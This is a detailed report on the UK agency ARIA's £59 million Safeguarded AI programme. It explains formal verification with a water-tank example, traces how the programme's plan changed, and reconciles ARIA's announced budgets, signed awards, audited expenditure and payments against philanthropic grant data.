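# Comparing ARIA and philanthropic spending on formal-methods AI safety

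## What is being compared, and the five stages of a funder's money

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does so. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, want to apply these techniques to AI systems and to the software and machines around them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds this work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has an announced budget of £59 million and is the best-known public funding in the area. Philanthropic funding comes from foundations, individual donors, and funds that collect donations and make grants. Any comparison of the two depends on what counts as spending, because funders, accountants and journalists use the word for several different sums.

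### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving a statement about every sequence of events that a mathematical model of a system allows, whereas testing means running the system on many inputs and looking for failures.

A water tank overflows if its level rises above 100 centimetres. Once a minute, a controller reads the level and runs the pump for the next minute if the level is 90 centimetres or below. Otherwise it leaves the pump off. The model assumes that the pump raises the level by at most 5 centimetres a minute and that water enters in no other way. If the level h at one reading is at most 90, then the level h′ at the next is at most 95. If h is above 90 but no more than 100, the pump is off, so h′ ≤ h ≤ 100. A tank within its limit at one reading is therefore within it at the next and, by the same argument, at every later reading. Ten years of testing could not establish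 this, because the tank might still overflow after the tests ended.

The proof applies only to the model of the tank. If the real gauge reads 4 centimetres too low, the pump can start a minute at a true level of 94 and fill the tank to 99, which is safe only because the designer left a margin. If the gauge reads 6 centimetres too low, the water can reach 101, which is over the limit. A storm over an uncovered tank would break the model's assumption about where water comes from. None of these problems would mean that the proof was wrong. The designer can also choose the wrong property to prove. A controller that never ran the pump would keep the water within the limit but leave the town without water.

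The technique has worked on real machines. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current thesis of the ARIA programme that Ammann directs, cites the US military research programme HACMS. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attack by testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. Ammann adds that writing proofs has historically scaled poorly to larger systems. The ARIA programme is betting that AI can now do much of that writing.

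Guaranteed safe AI is the agenda of building AI systems that come with this kind of argument. In May 2024, David Dalrymple, who led Safeguarded AI at its launch, and his co-authors defined guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the tank example, the two assumptions are the world model, "never above 100 centimetres" is the specification, and the verifier is whoever or whatever checks the two cases.

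The guarantees are quantitative, often bounds on a probability. For example, if the chance of a storm heavy enough to flood the tank is at most 1 in 10,000 on any given day, the chance of such a flood in a year is at most 365 in 10,000, or about 3.7%. Ammann gives a more demanding form, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

An AI controller would usually be a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written rule, so no one could check it with two lines of arithmetic. For these controllers, the programme relies on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. An AI searches for them and a small trusted program checks them, so nobody has to trust the AI. People must still trust the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, as Ammann acknowledges, and those were the source of the error in the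 tank example. It is still unknown whether anyone can write a good enough world model of, say, a national power grid, and part of the money funds research into that question. Other parts pay for proof software, tools that help humans audit specifications, and trials in particular industries. Totals for the field therefore vary with whether they include only guarantees about AI systems or also verified software and AI for mathematics.

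### The two kinds of payer

The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) set out ARIA's design, modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. The design centres on a programme manager with a personal scientific vision, a fixed term of three to five years and wide control of a budget. In the statement's example, an engineer receives £20 million over five years to develop a flying personal transport device, needs two approvals for each decision, and can start and stop projects at will. ARIA was legally established in January 2023, according to the UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023). It now calls these managers Programme Directors. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, created HACMS while at DARPA, according to ARIA's *Annual Report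 + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

ARIA divides its research into opportunity spaces, which are broad areas such as Mathematics for Safe AI. Each space contains one or more programmes. The programme in this space is Safeguarded AI, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. A space can also contain seed awards of £10,000 to £500,000 for ideas outside the main programme.

A UK government paper on ARIA's independence explains that the law allows only the Secretary of State to make grants to the agency. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology now provides the funding, and the June 2025 Spending Review allocated ARIA at least £1 billion. Ministers exempted ARIA from Freedom of Information requests to spare it the burden, so an outsider cannot use one to obtain a contract or a payment schedule. ARIA must still lay an annual report and accounts before Parliament, and the National Audit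 Office audits them. The accounts divide research costs only by opportunity space, so readers who want more detail depend on what ARIA publishes about its projects.

Philanthropy has no equivalent set of accounts. 360Giving, which maintains a UK standard for publishing grant data, says that no complete dataset of charitable grants exists, even for the UK. Much of the difficulty comes from regranting, in which one funder passes donated money to another that makes its own grants. 360Giving's *Guide to regranting* distinguishes seven forms, including a simple gift to a grantmaker, a pool to which several funders contribute, and a payment to a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives money on behalf of someone else. Suppose a donor gives £1 million to a fund, and the fund gives £900,000 of it to a laboratory. The donor's and the fund's grant lists, both accurate, add up to £1.9 million,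 although the laboratory received only £900,000. When a fiscal sponsor is involved, the listed amount may be right, but the list can name the sponsor instead of the laboratory, so a search for the laboratory finds nothing.

### From announcement to payment

A funder's money can pass through five stages. An announced budget is the amount a funder says it intends to spend, which is not binding. An award is the full value of a signed grant or contract, regardless of how much the recipient has received. Expenditure is the cost the accounts record for work done in a financial year, whether or not it has been paid for. Payment is money that has left the funder's bank account. Unspent money is whatever remains, which the funder can move to another project, cancel or, if it paid in advance, reclaim.

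ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) offers a grant "up to the Maximum Sum", so even an award sets only a maximum. After quarterly reviews, ARIA may raise the amount, lower it or end the agreement. Recipients spend their own money first and then claim it back, usually every quarter, with evidence for each item above £100.

A hypothetical funder announces £1.2 million in January 2025 for verified controllers in water systems. On 1 April it signs a three-year grant of £1 million with a university and reserves the other £200,000 for a second team it has yet to choose. The university hires slowly. Its work costs £40,000 in the first quarter, £70,000 in the second, £90,000 in the third and £100,000 in the fourth. By 31 March 2026 the funder has paid the university's claims for the first three quarters but has not received the claim for the fourth.

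| Stage | Figure on 31 March 2026 | Where a reader would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced budget | £1,200,000 | Press release |
| Award | £1,000,000 | List of grants |
| Expenditure to date | £300,000 | Annual accounts |
| Payments to date | £200,000 | Bank or payment records |

All four figures are true on the same day, and the largest is six times the smallest.

The university still cannot fill a post in the second year. At a review in autumn 2026, the university and the funder agree to cut the grant to £850,000, and the funder awards the freed £150,000 to a company. The funder never finds its second team and cancels the £200,000. By March 2028 the university has done work costing £830,000 and leaves the last £20,000 unclaimed. Once the funder has settled the final invoices, and if the company uses its whole grant, expenditure and payments both total £980,000. Adding up the two grants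 as the funder first published them gives £1.15 million, because the reallocated £150,000 is counted in both.

The order of the stages can also change. A foundation that transferred the whole £1 million on signing would report £1 million in payments at the end of the first year, when only £300,000 of work had been done. ARIA pays in advance only in a few exceptional cases.

ARIA's actual figures vary in the same way. For the year to March 2026, the agency had an authorised spending limit of £183.9 million. It signed new agreements worth £221 million, and its active research agreements totalled £514.1 million at the year's end. It recorded expenditure of £152.3 million, while its operations used a net £134.6 million in cash. These sums cover the whole agency, in which Safeguarded AI is one of 15 programmes. The largest figure is nearly four times the smallest, yet a newspaper could correctly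 report either. ARIA does not necessarily have to pay the full £514.1 million, because the agreements let it stop future payments at 60 days' notice.

The gap of about £17.7 million between expenditure and cash comes mostly from bills that ARIA had yet to pay. These grew by £24.7 million over the year, partly offset by a £7.1 million increase in prepayments. Expenditure is also partly an estimate, because when a recipient has not yet submitted a verified claim, ARIA works out the cost from quarterly reports and a model of how past projects progressed. ARIA finished £31.7 million under its limit. It says it does not try to use the full amount, since its directors are supposed to expand some projects and stop others as results come in.

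Donors' records mostly cover a different stage. 360Giving's *Reference*, the technical description of its standard, requires funders to publish the amount awarded and the date of the decision, but makes the amount paid optional. Using the most readily available figures therefore means comparing ARIA's expenditure with philanthropic awards. At the end of its first year, the invented grant would add £300,000 to ARIA's total but £1 million to a foundation's.

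### What people want from the comparison

The UK government's guidance on the 360Giving standard lists comparison with trusts and foundations as one benefit of publishing government grants. For formal methods in AI safety, people have three specific worries.

One is dependence on a single funder. If ARIA pays for most of the field, the end of one programme in 2027 could remove most of the field's income, and a director's change of mind could remove some of it sooner. Current awards and their end dates are a much better guide to this risk than lifetime totals, because they show more clearly who would be left without salaries.

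Donors want to know whether the field needs more money from them. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) justified the programme partly by saying that "very little R&D" had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety, but it gave no figure, and ARIA was explaining its own decision. Even a firm figure would not show what the next £100,000 could buy. ARIA might spend ten times as much as donors and still leave good groups without money, for instance because it concentrates on applicants based in the UK. Across all its programmes, 14.6% of the research funding it awarded in 2025–26 went abroad.

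The remaining worry is that government money has replaced donors' money, which economists call crowding out. The UK government raised a version of this worry in 2021, when it said that ARIA should share costs with a private partner only if the partner would not otherwise pay for similar work alone. Ministers had companies in mind, but the same reasoning applies to foundations. ARIA does not let a recipient take a second grant for the same activities, so a donor whose grantee wins ARIA funding must find something else to support or leave. ARIA does not object if others pay for adjacent work. But Ammann lists among the criteria for any ARIA programme that its goal is unlikely to be reached without the agency. If Safeguarded AI met that criterion, there was little private money to displace. A large ARIA share at one date is consistent with either explanation. Distinguishing them would require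 knowing what donors gave before and after the programme began in 2024, preferably to the same recipients, and what they would have given without the programme.

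## What ARIA announced, and how the plan changed

When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, it said it was directing £59 million over four years to researchers and engineers. It still listed that figure on the programme's funding page in early December 2026. In between, ARIA cancelled the largest award in its plan, dropped the second round of another competition and moved its applied work into verified software, which it had deliberately left out in 2024. Most of the evidence is in ARIA's calls for proposals, where it invites applications and states how much money is available.

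### The original breakdown

The programme had three parts. The first would build tools: a mathematical language for world models and specifications, software to store them and check proofs, user interfaces for that software, and methods for deciding collectively which risks are acceptable. The second would train AI systems to use the tools. The third would test the results in fields such as energy, transport and clinical trials. ARIA hoped to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other AI agents' proposed actions against a world model and a safety specification.

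ARIA opened the competitions one at a time, starting with theory in April 2024 because most of the programme depended on whether that work progressed. The applications call followed in August, the sociotechnical call in October, the infrastructure and interfaces call in February 2025, and the first machine-learning call in April 2025. In four of the five calls, ARIA also gave a funding amount for a later phase.

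| Work | First call | First phase | Later phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | April 2024 | £3.5m | £1.9m |
| Applications | August 2024 | £5.4m | £8.4m |
| Sociotechnical research | October 2024 | £3.4m | £1.0m |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | February 2025 | £14.2m | none |
| Machine learning | April 2025 | £1.0m | £18.0m |
| Total | | £27.5m | £29.3m |

The two columns add up to £56.8 million, which leaves £2.2 million, about 4% of the £59 million, unexplained. The gap could also be £2.4 million, because ARIA put the later applications phase at £8.4 million in the summary of its call and at £8.2 million further on. The remainder may be a reserve, running costs or rounding, but nothing in the calls confirms which.

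ARIA never planned to spend the £59 million evenly over four years. About three-quarters of it was for work due to start in mid-2025 or later. The average of £14.75 million a year is therefore a poor basis for comparing a single year of the programme with a single year of donations.

The £18 million award was the largest item, at almost a third of the headline funding. ARIA wanted one British non-profit organisation to take frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and train them further to write world models, reason consistently from them, check whether a plan is safe, and control equipment with a safe fallback. It barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could set up an affiliated non-profit instead. Applicants could use up to 40 of their 50 pages to answer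 questions about the organisation.

In the June 2025 call for the £18 million award, ARIA also required applicants to provide evidence of at least £3.6 million in outside commitments, which could be conditional on winning. Some private or philanthropic money for this field may therefore have depended on ARIA's decision. ARIA had told applicants from the start that it might turn everyone down. An early notice made the grant conditional on credible proposals, and in the April call ARIA wrote that "we may choose to fund zero teams".

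### Why ARIA stopped the £18 million award

ARIA set an application deadline of 1 October 2025 and planned to tell applicants the result on 17 November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained why there would be no winner. He had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, approved the decision on a call. Dalrymple places the conversation close to the application deadline, so ARIA probably made the decision some weeks before it published the interview.

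His reason was that he now thought many of the abilities the £18 million organisation was supposed to develop would soon appear in general-purpose models anyway, so the money would add little. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations.

The argument is strongest for writing proofs. ARIA later cited a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models wrote programs and proved them correct for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. No one had trained those models for Safeguarded AI. The organisation's brief also included building a trustworthy model of a power grid, which is a different skill. In the interview, Dalrymple offered no comparable evidence about that skill, only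 the general trend.

The original plan also assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI systems closed and let the public use them only through gatekeepers. ARIA wrote in 2026 that the pace of progress had falsified this assumption. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient to AI-enabled harm.

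ARIA then dropped the later applications phase, which would have paid two to four teams to turn their pilots into products. It let the existing pilots run to their planned end and considered extending a few of the best. One pilot, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The cancelled machine-learning award and applications phase together came to £26.4 million, or 45% of the announced budget.

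Under the 2025 timetable, the cancelled organisation would also have maintained the new software after the programme, taking over in August or September 2027. Ammann now lists the upkeep of the open-source tools among the programme's unanswered questions. This may be a gap that donors who want the tools to survive could fill.

Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann has replaced him as programme director. ARIA told the tooling teams that the handover did not change their contracts, funding or objectives. Ammann already knew the change of plan well, because she had helped to run the programme since before it began and took part in the conversation that ended the £18 million selection.

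### The cybersecurity calls

On 20 May 2026, ARIA opened a call for verified cybersecurity software. The call document confirms the reported total of £20 million. ARIA wanted three to six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security-critical software and prove its most important properties. One example of such software is the part of a server that handles remote logins, where a single bug can give an attacker control of the machine. A separate "Red Team", paid £2–3 million, would attack the software. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks and one for choosing a harder target.

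In August 2024, ARIA told applicants that verified software was outside the scope of its call because AI researchers already considered such software possible and valuable, while ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible. It said it planned a separate call for that work. By 2026, ARIA argued that AI had made attacks much cheaper and could do the same for proofs. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years. A Blue Team of two to four people working for 15 months has at most five person-years, so ARIA is paying for a large increase in speed as well as for the software itself.

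ARIA expected teams to budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Roughly seven cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so at the upper end computing would come to £1.4 million, or between 40% and 56% of an award. ARIA planned to hire the Red Team under a service contract and give the Blue Teams research funding, so a list of research grants could leave the Red Team out.

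ARIA planned to notify the first applicants by 31 July 2026 and start the projects on 1 September. On 4 September it opened a rolling call for more Blue Teams, with a first cut-off on 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for prospective applicants. ARIA reserved the right to make no awards in any given round. On 3 December, ARIA still said on its funding page that it would announce the winners of the original competition "in the coming months".

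The rolling call does not show how much money remains. In late November, ARIA's *Funding* still listed £20 million and three to six teams, the same numbers as in May. If ARIA had made awards in the summer, it had not subtracted them from these figures.

ARIA wants projects of 10 to 15 months, and they must finish by the end of November 2027, so even the shortest must start by about the beginning of February. If the next round follows the same quarterly schedule, its applicants will get decisions at the end of February, which is too late. ARIA could accept shorter projects, extend the programme or leave some of the money unspent. In May, Ammann was still considering another call for applications in 2027, although the programme is due to end that December.

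### Fitting the new plan into £59 million

Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives the fullest account of where the money went. She writes that the programme moved the £18 million into tooling, which was by then fully funded, and that some of the money for applications had yet to be allocated. "Fully funded" here means ARIA had assigned the money, but under the original timetable ARIA could still end the infrastructure and interface teams' projects at a review around June 2026.

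"Technical Area 2" meant machine learning until the change of plan, when Ammann gave the number to applications, which had been Technical Area 3. The £18 million listed for Technical Area 2 in one document was for machine learning, and the £20 million in another is for applications, so the second figure is not an increase in the first. ARIA's funding page still includes the old sentence about the £18 million award, under a notice that the area has been cancelled.

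The published amounts also do not fit together:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tooling, as originally planned | £24.0m |
| Money moved from machine learning to tooling | £18.0m |
| Application pilots | £5.4m |
| Grants to prepare machine-learning proposals | £1.0m |
| Cybersecurity call | £20.0m |
| Total | £68.4m |

That is £9.4 million more than the headline. Neither the thesis nor the cybersecurity call explains the difference. The tooling teams may have received less than the calls offered, or ARIA may have moved only part of the £18 million. It may also have dropped some of the smaller later phases. The £1 million call for studies of social impact, expected around late 2026, was not among the calls open that November. ARIA may also have added money from elsewhere in its budget.

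The simplest explanation is that ARIA does not expect to award the whole £20 million. Three Blue Teams at the lowest price and a Red Team at £2 million would cost £9.5 million. Excluding the cybersecurity call, the items in the table come to £48.4 million, which leaves £10.6 million, just enough for this. Six Blue Teams and a Red Team at the highest prices would cost £24 million, more than the call's £20 million. Only the signed agreements can show how much ARIA awards.

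The calls are much better evidence of ARIA's priorities than the accounts. Tooling had about 41% of the £59 million in the original plan, and its share rose to 71% if the whole £18 million moved there. The calls show the move into verified software just as clearly, while the accounts would not reveal it. ARIA presents that work as part of the same £59 million programme, though whether it counts as AI safety is a separate question.

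ARIA's calls are weak evidence of what it spent, even where it kept to its plan. It expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards, but by June 2026 its list of funded projects had 22 theory entries. The original call doesn't show whether the cost grew with the number of teams. The call for the £18 million award gave an exact sum and a date for choosing the winner, but ARIA did not make the award.

By late November 2026, ARIA had also moved Safeguarded AI from the Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space to Trust Everything, Everywhere, which includes the £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme. If ARIA keeps reporting research costs only by opportunity space, its future accounts could combine the two programmes' costs in a single line.

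## What ARIA has signed and spent

Each quarter, ARIA lists the grants and contracts it has signed, usually with the name of the programme. Each summer, it publishes audited accounts with a spending figure for every opportunity space. By the end of June 2026, the lists included at least £40 million of Safeguarded AI agreements. The accounts show that ARIA had spent £16.9 million in the programme's opportunity space by the end of March 2026, including some on seed awards outside the programme.

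### New awards

Each quarterly document lists the competitions ARIA expects to open, followed by tables of newly signed agreements, large amendments to older ones, and payments. The forecasts are unreliable. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for October to December 2024 listed a Safeguarded AI competition due to open in February 2025 with a budget of "circa £30-50M". The call ARIA opened that month offered £14.2 million.

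The tables of signed agreements are much better evidence. They cover every agreement above £25,000, and ARIA labels programme awards "Safeguarded AI Programme" and seed awards "Mathematics for Safe AI Opportunity Space", so a reader can total each type separately.

| Quarter | Programme awards | Value | Seed awards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 21 | £5,255,935 | 0 | £0 |
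| October–December 2024 | 3 | £1,162,967 | 0 | £0 |
| January–March 2025 | 11 | £5,062,945 | 0 | £0 |
| April–June 2025 | 7 | £3,434,338 | 3 | £1,474,844 |
| July–September 2025 | 9 | £14,781,193 | 10 | £2,944,072 |
| January–March 2026 | 1 | £186,017 | 0 | £0 |
| April–June 2026 | 0 | £0 | 1 | £202,324 |
| Total | 52 | £29,883,395 | 14 | £4,621,240 |

The table leaves out October to December 2025 and everything after June 2026, so its totals are minimums. It would exclude any cybersecurity awards that ARIA signed in the summer of 2026. It also omits the quarter before July 2024, but this probably matters little because the first programme projects began in July, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025).

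The table counts an £89,484 grant to the University of Oxford once, although it appears twice in the first list with the same date and length. The table also includes a £44,099 letter of intent to Hash from June 2025, which may overlap with the much larger contract Hash signed six weeks later.

ARIA does not say which call each award came from, but the dates and lengths are strong evidence. The 21 awards in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September 2024 are almost certainly the theory projects, since no other competition had got far enough. They came to £5.3 million, about 50% more than the £3.5 million ARIA had offered for the first phase and close to the £5.4 million it had planned for both phases. Funding more theory teams than expected therefore cost more, at least at the start.

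Hash signed a contract for £818,134 in December 2024, and eight more awards of 10 to 15 months followed in January and February 2025, as listed in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for that quarter. If these nine awards are the application pilots, they cost £4.8 million, within the £5.4 million on offer.

More than half the value of the new programme awards in the table, excluding seeds, comes from the first half of the 2025–26 financial year. The largest award in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June 2025 was £1,150,801 to the University of Warwick. The next quarter was far bigger, and ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September lists contracts with the software developers Obsidian Systems (£3,998,455), Ink & Switch (£3,202,021) and Hash (£3,039,947). Seven of that quarter's nine programme awards last 15 months or more, and they total £14.6 million. The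 February call for infrastructure and interfaces had offered £14.2 million, so in this case the call was a good guide to what ARIA signed.

The other two awards that quarter lasted three months each and totalled £206,725. ARIA had set aside £1 million for grants to prepare bids for the £18 million machine-learning award, and these two look like those grants. If so, ARIA used only about a fifth of the £1 million, unless it signed more of these grants later.

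ARIA set a combined limit of £5 million for the seed awards. It signed £4.6 million of them in the seven quarters, so it probably signed few more in the quarters outside the table. The largest award was £499,977 to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, just under the £500,000 limit for a single award.

ARIA was slower to commit money to Safeguarded AI than to its other early programmes. By the end of March 2025, it had signed awards worth £11.5 million, or 19% of the programme's £59 million. Across its first seven programmes, ARIA had contracted £219 million of the £471 million it had approved, or 46%. The difference fits the original plan, which left most of the tooling and machine-learning money until mid-2025 or later.

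### Increases to existing agreements

New awards almost stopped in 2026. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March lists one, a six-month grant of £186,017 to Timaeus Research. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June lists none for Safeguarded AI and one seed award, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Counting only new awards would make it look as if ARIA had stopped funding the area.

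Between April and June 2026, ARIA added £12.7 million to six agreements it had already signed. Its table of amendments does not name the programme, but subtracting the increase from the new total usually gives the value of an earlier contract whose programme is known. For example, ARIA increased one of Hash's contracts by £5,690,528, to £6,508,662. The contract was therefore worth £818,134 before the increase, exactly the value of the Safeguarded AI contract Hash signed in December 2024. The same method identifies the programme for Ink & Switch, the University of Birmingham, Topos Research UK and the software company Galois.

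The figures match less neatly for the Topos Institute, the American sister organisation of Topos Research UK. Before its increase of £376,814, its grant was worth £617,188, about twice the original award of £304,866, so ARIA must have added £312,322 in between. It may have done so in October to December 2025, just after the original 12-month grant was due to end. If so, the missing quarter includes at least some money for the programme. The totals here exclude an increase of £1,170,237 for University College London because it matches none of the university's Safeguarded AI awards.

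The six recipients with the most money, counting only amendments in the lists, were:

| Recipient | Original awards | Later increases | Total by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | £818,134 and £3,039,947 | £5,690,528 | £9,548,609 |
| Ink & Switch | £3,202,021 | £1,713,263 | £4,915,284 |
| Obsidian Systems | £3,998,455 | none listed | £3,998,455 |
| Galois | £177,006 | £3,207,125 | £3,384,131 |
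| Topos Research UK | £475,116 and £1,439,364 | £1,450,194 | £3,364,674 |
| University of Birmingham | £596,349, £623,522 and £583,279 | £886,268 | £2,689,418 |

The increase in Hash's funding is larger than the £5.4 million ARIA offered for the whole first round of application pilots. ARIA describes the change only as an extension of scope and duration with more money. Hash may be continuing its pilot on a much larger scale, or ARIA may have used the old contract to pay for new tooling work. The second explanation would fit the programme's change of plan, but the amendment table doesn't show which is correct.

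Galois is harder to classify. It started with a seed award of £177,006, but its agreement is now 19 times as large and nearly seven times the seed-award maximum, so ARIA has probably brought it into the programme. No label in the table confirms this, and the £3.2 million increase is large enough to keep separate.

The 52 awards and their listed increases total £40.0 million. The Galois increase brings this to £43.2 million, or 73% of the £59 million headline figure. The original seed awards add £4.6 million, for a total of £47.8 million across the opportunity space.

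On these figures, ARIA could award most of the £20 million cybersecurity call without exceeding its announced budget of £59 million. At the end of June, £15.8 million of that budget was still unsigned if Galois counts as part of the programme, or £19.0 million if it does not. Both amounts are above the £10.6 million implied by ARIA's calls, though they could be lower once the missing quarter is included.

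ARIA's forecast for the following quarter also included a £10 million rolling call shared between Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, its programme on secure cooperation between AI agents. ARIA did not specify how the money would be split between them. If the £10 million is additional to the cybersecurity call, it leaves much less room under the headline figure. It could also be the same rolling call that ARIA opened in September for more Blue Teams.

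### What the audited accounts show

ARIA's accounts answer a different question: how much work its recipients have done. Note 4 to the accounts gives these figures for research expenditure:

| Period | Mathematics for Safe AI | All ARIA research |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to March 2024 | £0 | £0 |
| 2024–25 | £2.323m | £16.517m |
| 2025–26 | £14.554m | £128.471m |
| Total | £16.877m | £144.988m |

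ARIA recorded no research spending in its first accounting period, which ran for just over 14 months from its creation, and had no research commitments at the end of it. The figures for its two years of research spending come from later accounts, including its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). These audited figures are the most reliable evidence of what the research has cost.

The £16.9 million in Note 4 is about 29% of the £59 million headline figure, but it includes seed awards, which the headline figure excludes. ARIA does not publish how much of the spending went to seed awards. If each seed recipient had spent its money evenly from the day of signing, seed awards would account for about £2.9 million, leaving £14.0 million for Safeguarded AI, or 24% of the headline figure. If every seed recipient in the table had spent its whole award by March 2026, Safeguarded AI would still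 have spent £12.5 million, or 21%. Any seed awards missing from the lists would slightly lower both estimates of Safeguarded AI's spending.

The 2025–26 figure was close to the announced budget's average of £14.75 million a year, but the previous year's was less than a sixth as large. ARIA still had about £45 million of the budget to spend in the 21 months before the programme's planned end. Spending it on schedule would require about £2.1 million a month, compared with just under £1 million in 2025–26. The increases signed in spring 2026 should raise the rate, but ARIA could still spend well below the announced budget.

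The research spending figures in Note 4 of the accounts also exclude much of the cost of running ARIA. They cover grants, contracts and other costs directly attributable to research, such as programme workshops, but not staff pay, rent, legal advice or the outside specialists who help its directors manage awards. In 2025–26 the excluded costs came to £23.8 million, or 18.5p for every pound of research spending. Dividing them among programmes in proportion to research spending would add about £2.7 million to Mathematics for Safe AI that year.

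This estimate is rough because a new programme may need more attention than its spending suggests. ARIA's overheads should probably be left out of a comparison with philanthropy, since a foundation's grants do not include the salaries of the people who chose them. Counting overheads only for ARIA would make its contribution look larger.

Other parts of Note 4 also include spending that may help the field. ARIA spent £17.7 million in 2025–26 on Activation Partners, organisations that help its researchers build prototypes, recruit people or start companies. One of them, Amodo Design, supports more than 55 teams across all of ARIA's opportunity spaces. None of that spending appears under Mathematics for Safe AI, and the accounts give no basis for assigning it a share.

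### Why spending is lower than awards

By the end of March 2026, ARIA had signed at least £34.9 million of programme and seed agreements in this area. Recipients had done work costing £16.9 million, which is £18.0 million less than that total.

Most of this gap is money for work that was not yet due. If every recipient had spent its award evenly from the signing date, total spending by 31 March would have been about £20.4 million. The other £14.5 million was for later months, because many of the largest contracts had started only in the summer of 2025 and ran for more than two years. Actual spending was about £3.5 million below the £20.4 million estimate. Slow recruitment and the time between signing an agreement and starting work are likely reasons.

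Across ARIA as a whole, about 28% of the value of active agreements had been spent, compared with 48% for the listed agreements in Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA calculated that £370.4 million of its £514.1 million in active agreements was for future spending. The programme's higher share probably reflects its many theory grants and pilots that lasted only 12 to 15 months. The difference would narrow if the missing quarter contained large awards.

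Payment in arrears does not contribute to this gap, but it does make ARIA's payments lag behind its expenditure. At the end of March 2025, ARIA had yet to pay for £8.9 million of the research in its accounts, more than half of that year's research spending. A year later, the unpaid amount had grown to £28.7 million, or 22% of that year's much larger research spending.

From April to June 2026, ARIA paid 97.9% of its invoices within 30 days, so most of the recent delay must arise earlier, while recipients complete the work, prepare their claims and wait for ARIA to check them.

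Ink & Switch is a useful example because it has only one award in the lists, so all its payments should belong to the same project. It signed its £3,202,021 contract on 14 July 2025. The contract's stated length was 42 months, which at an even rate would mean about £76,000 a month. ARIA listed no payment to it above £25,000 between July and September 2025. In January to March 2026, it listed three:

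| Date | Payment |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | £145,458 |
| 3 March 2026 | £114,736 |
| 24 March 2026 | £136,602 |
| Total | £396,796 |

The three payments equal 12% of the original contract. They may not cover all the work Ink & Switch had done by the end of March, because ARIA paid it another £222,943 on 6 May and £132,988 on 19 May. If all of the 6 May payment was for work before April, spending by the end of March would have been at least £619,739, over 50% more than the three payments. It would be higher if ARIA had also paid for work in October to December 2025.

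On 21 April, ARIA increased Ink & Switch's contract to £4,915,284 without extending it. Someone looking up the contract at the end of June could therefore find an original award of £3.2 million, a current award of £4.9 million, and listed payments of £752,727 in the first half of 2026, less than a sixth of the current award.

ARIA could still end the contract with 60 days' notice. At the average rate of payment in the first half of 2026, 60 days of work by Ink & Switch costs about £250,000. If ARIA gave notice, it might have to pay for those 60 days and any earlier unpaid work, but the rest of the £4.9 million would remain unspent. The award is a good measure of what ARIA currently intends to fund, but the notice period matters more to anyone whose salary depends on the contract.

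The stated length of the contract is also puzzling. A 42-month contract starting in July 2025 would end in January 2029, a year after Safeguarded AI is due to finish. ARIA may have agreed to support the software after the programme ends, or 42 may be a typo for 24. At the rate ARIA paid between January and March, the original contract would have lasted about 24 months.

Other companies with similar awards received money at very different rates. Obsidian Systems has the largest original contract in the lists, worth almost £4.0 million over 27 months, or about £444,000 a quarter at an even rate. In January to March 2026, ARIA listed payments of £196,028 to Obsidian. That was half of what Ink & Switch received in the same quarter, although Obsidian's contract was 25% larger at the time.

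### Gaps in ARIA's records

Ink & Switch is an unusually simple case. ARIA's payment table names the supplier but not the programme, so it is impossible to total the payments for Safeguarded AI. From April to June 2026, ARIA listed seven payments to University College London, totalling £1.56 million. The university has three awards from Safeguarded AI and others from programmes on plants, brain technology and robotics, and the table doesn't show which award each payment was for.

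The £25,000 threshold also excludes some payments from the table. ARIA listed ten payments to Hash in the same quarter, totalling £598,582. Two of them were below £27,000, so slightly smaller claims would not have been listed. The threshold affects the awards total much less, because few research projects of this kind cost under £25,000.

The rule for amendments is more serious because ARIA lists a change only if it exceeds 50% of the agreement's original value. The £1,713,263 increase for Ink & Switch was 53.5%, and ARIA would not have listed it if it had been about £112,000 smaller. Obsidian could have received nearly £2 million more without any entry in the table. Several unlisted increases could put the true total millions of pounds above the listed one.

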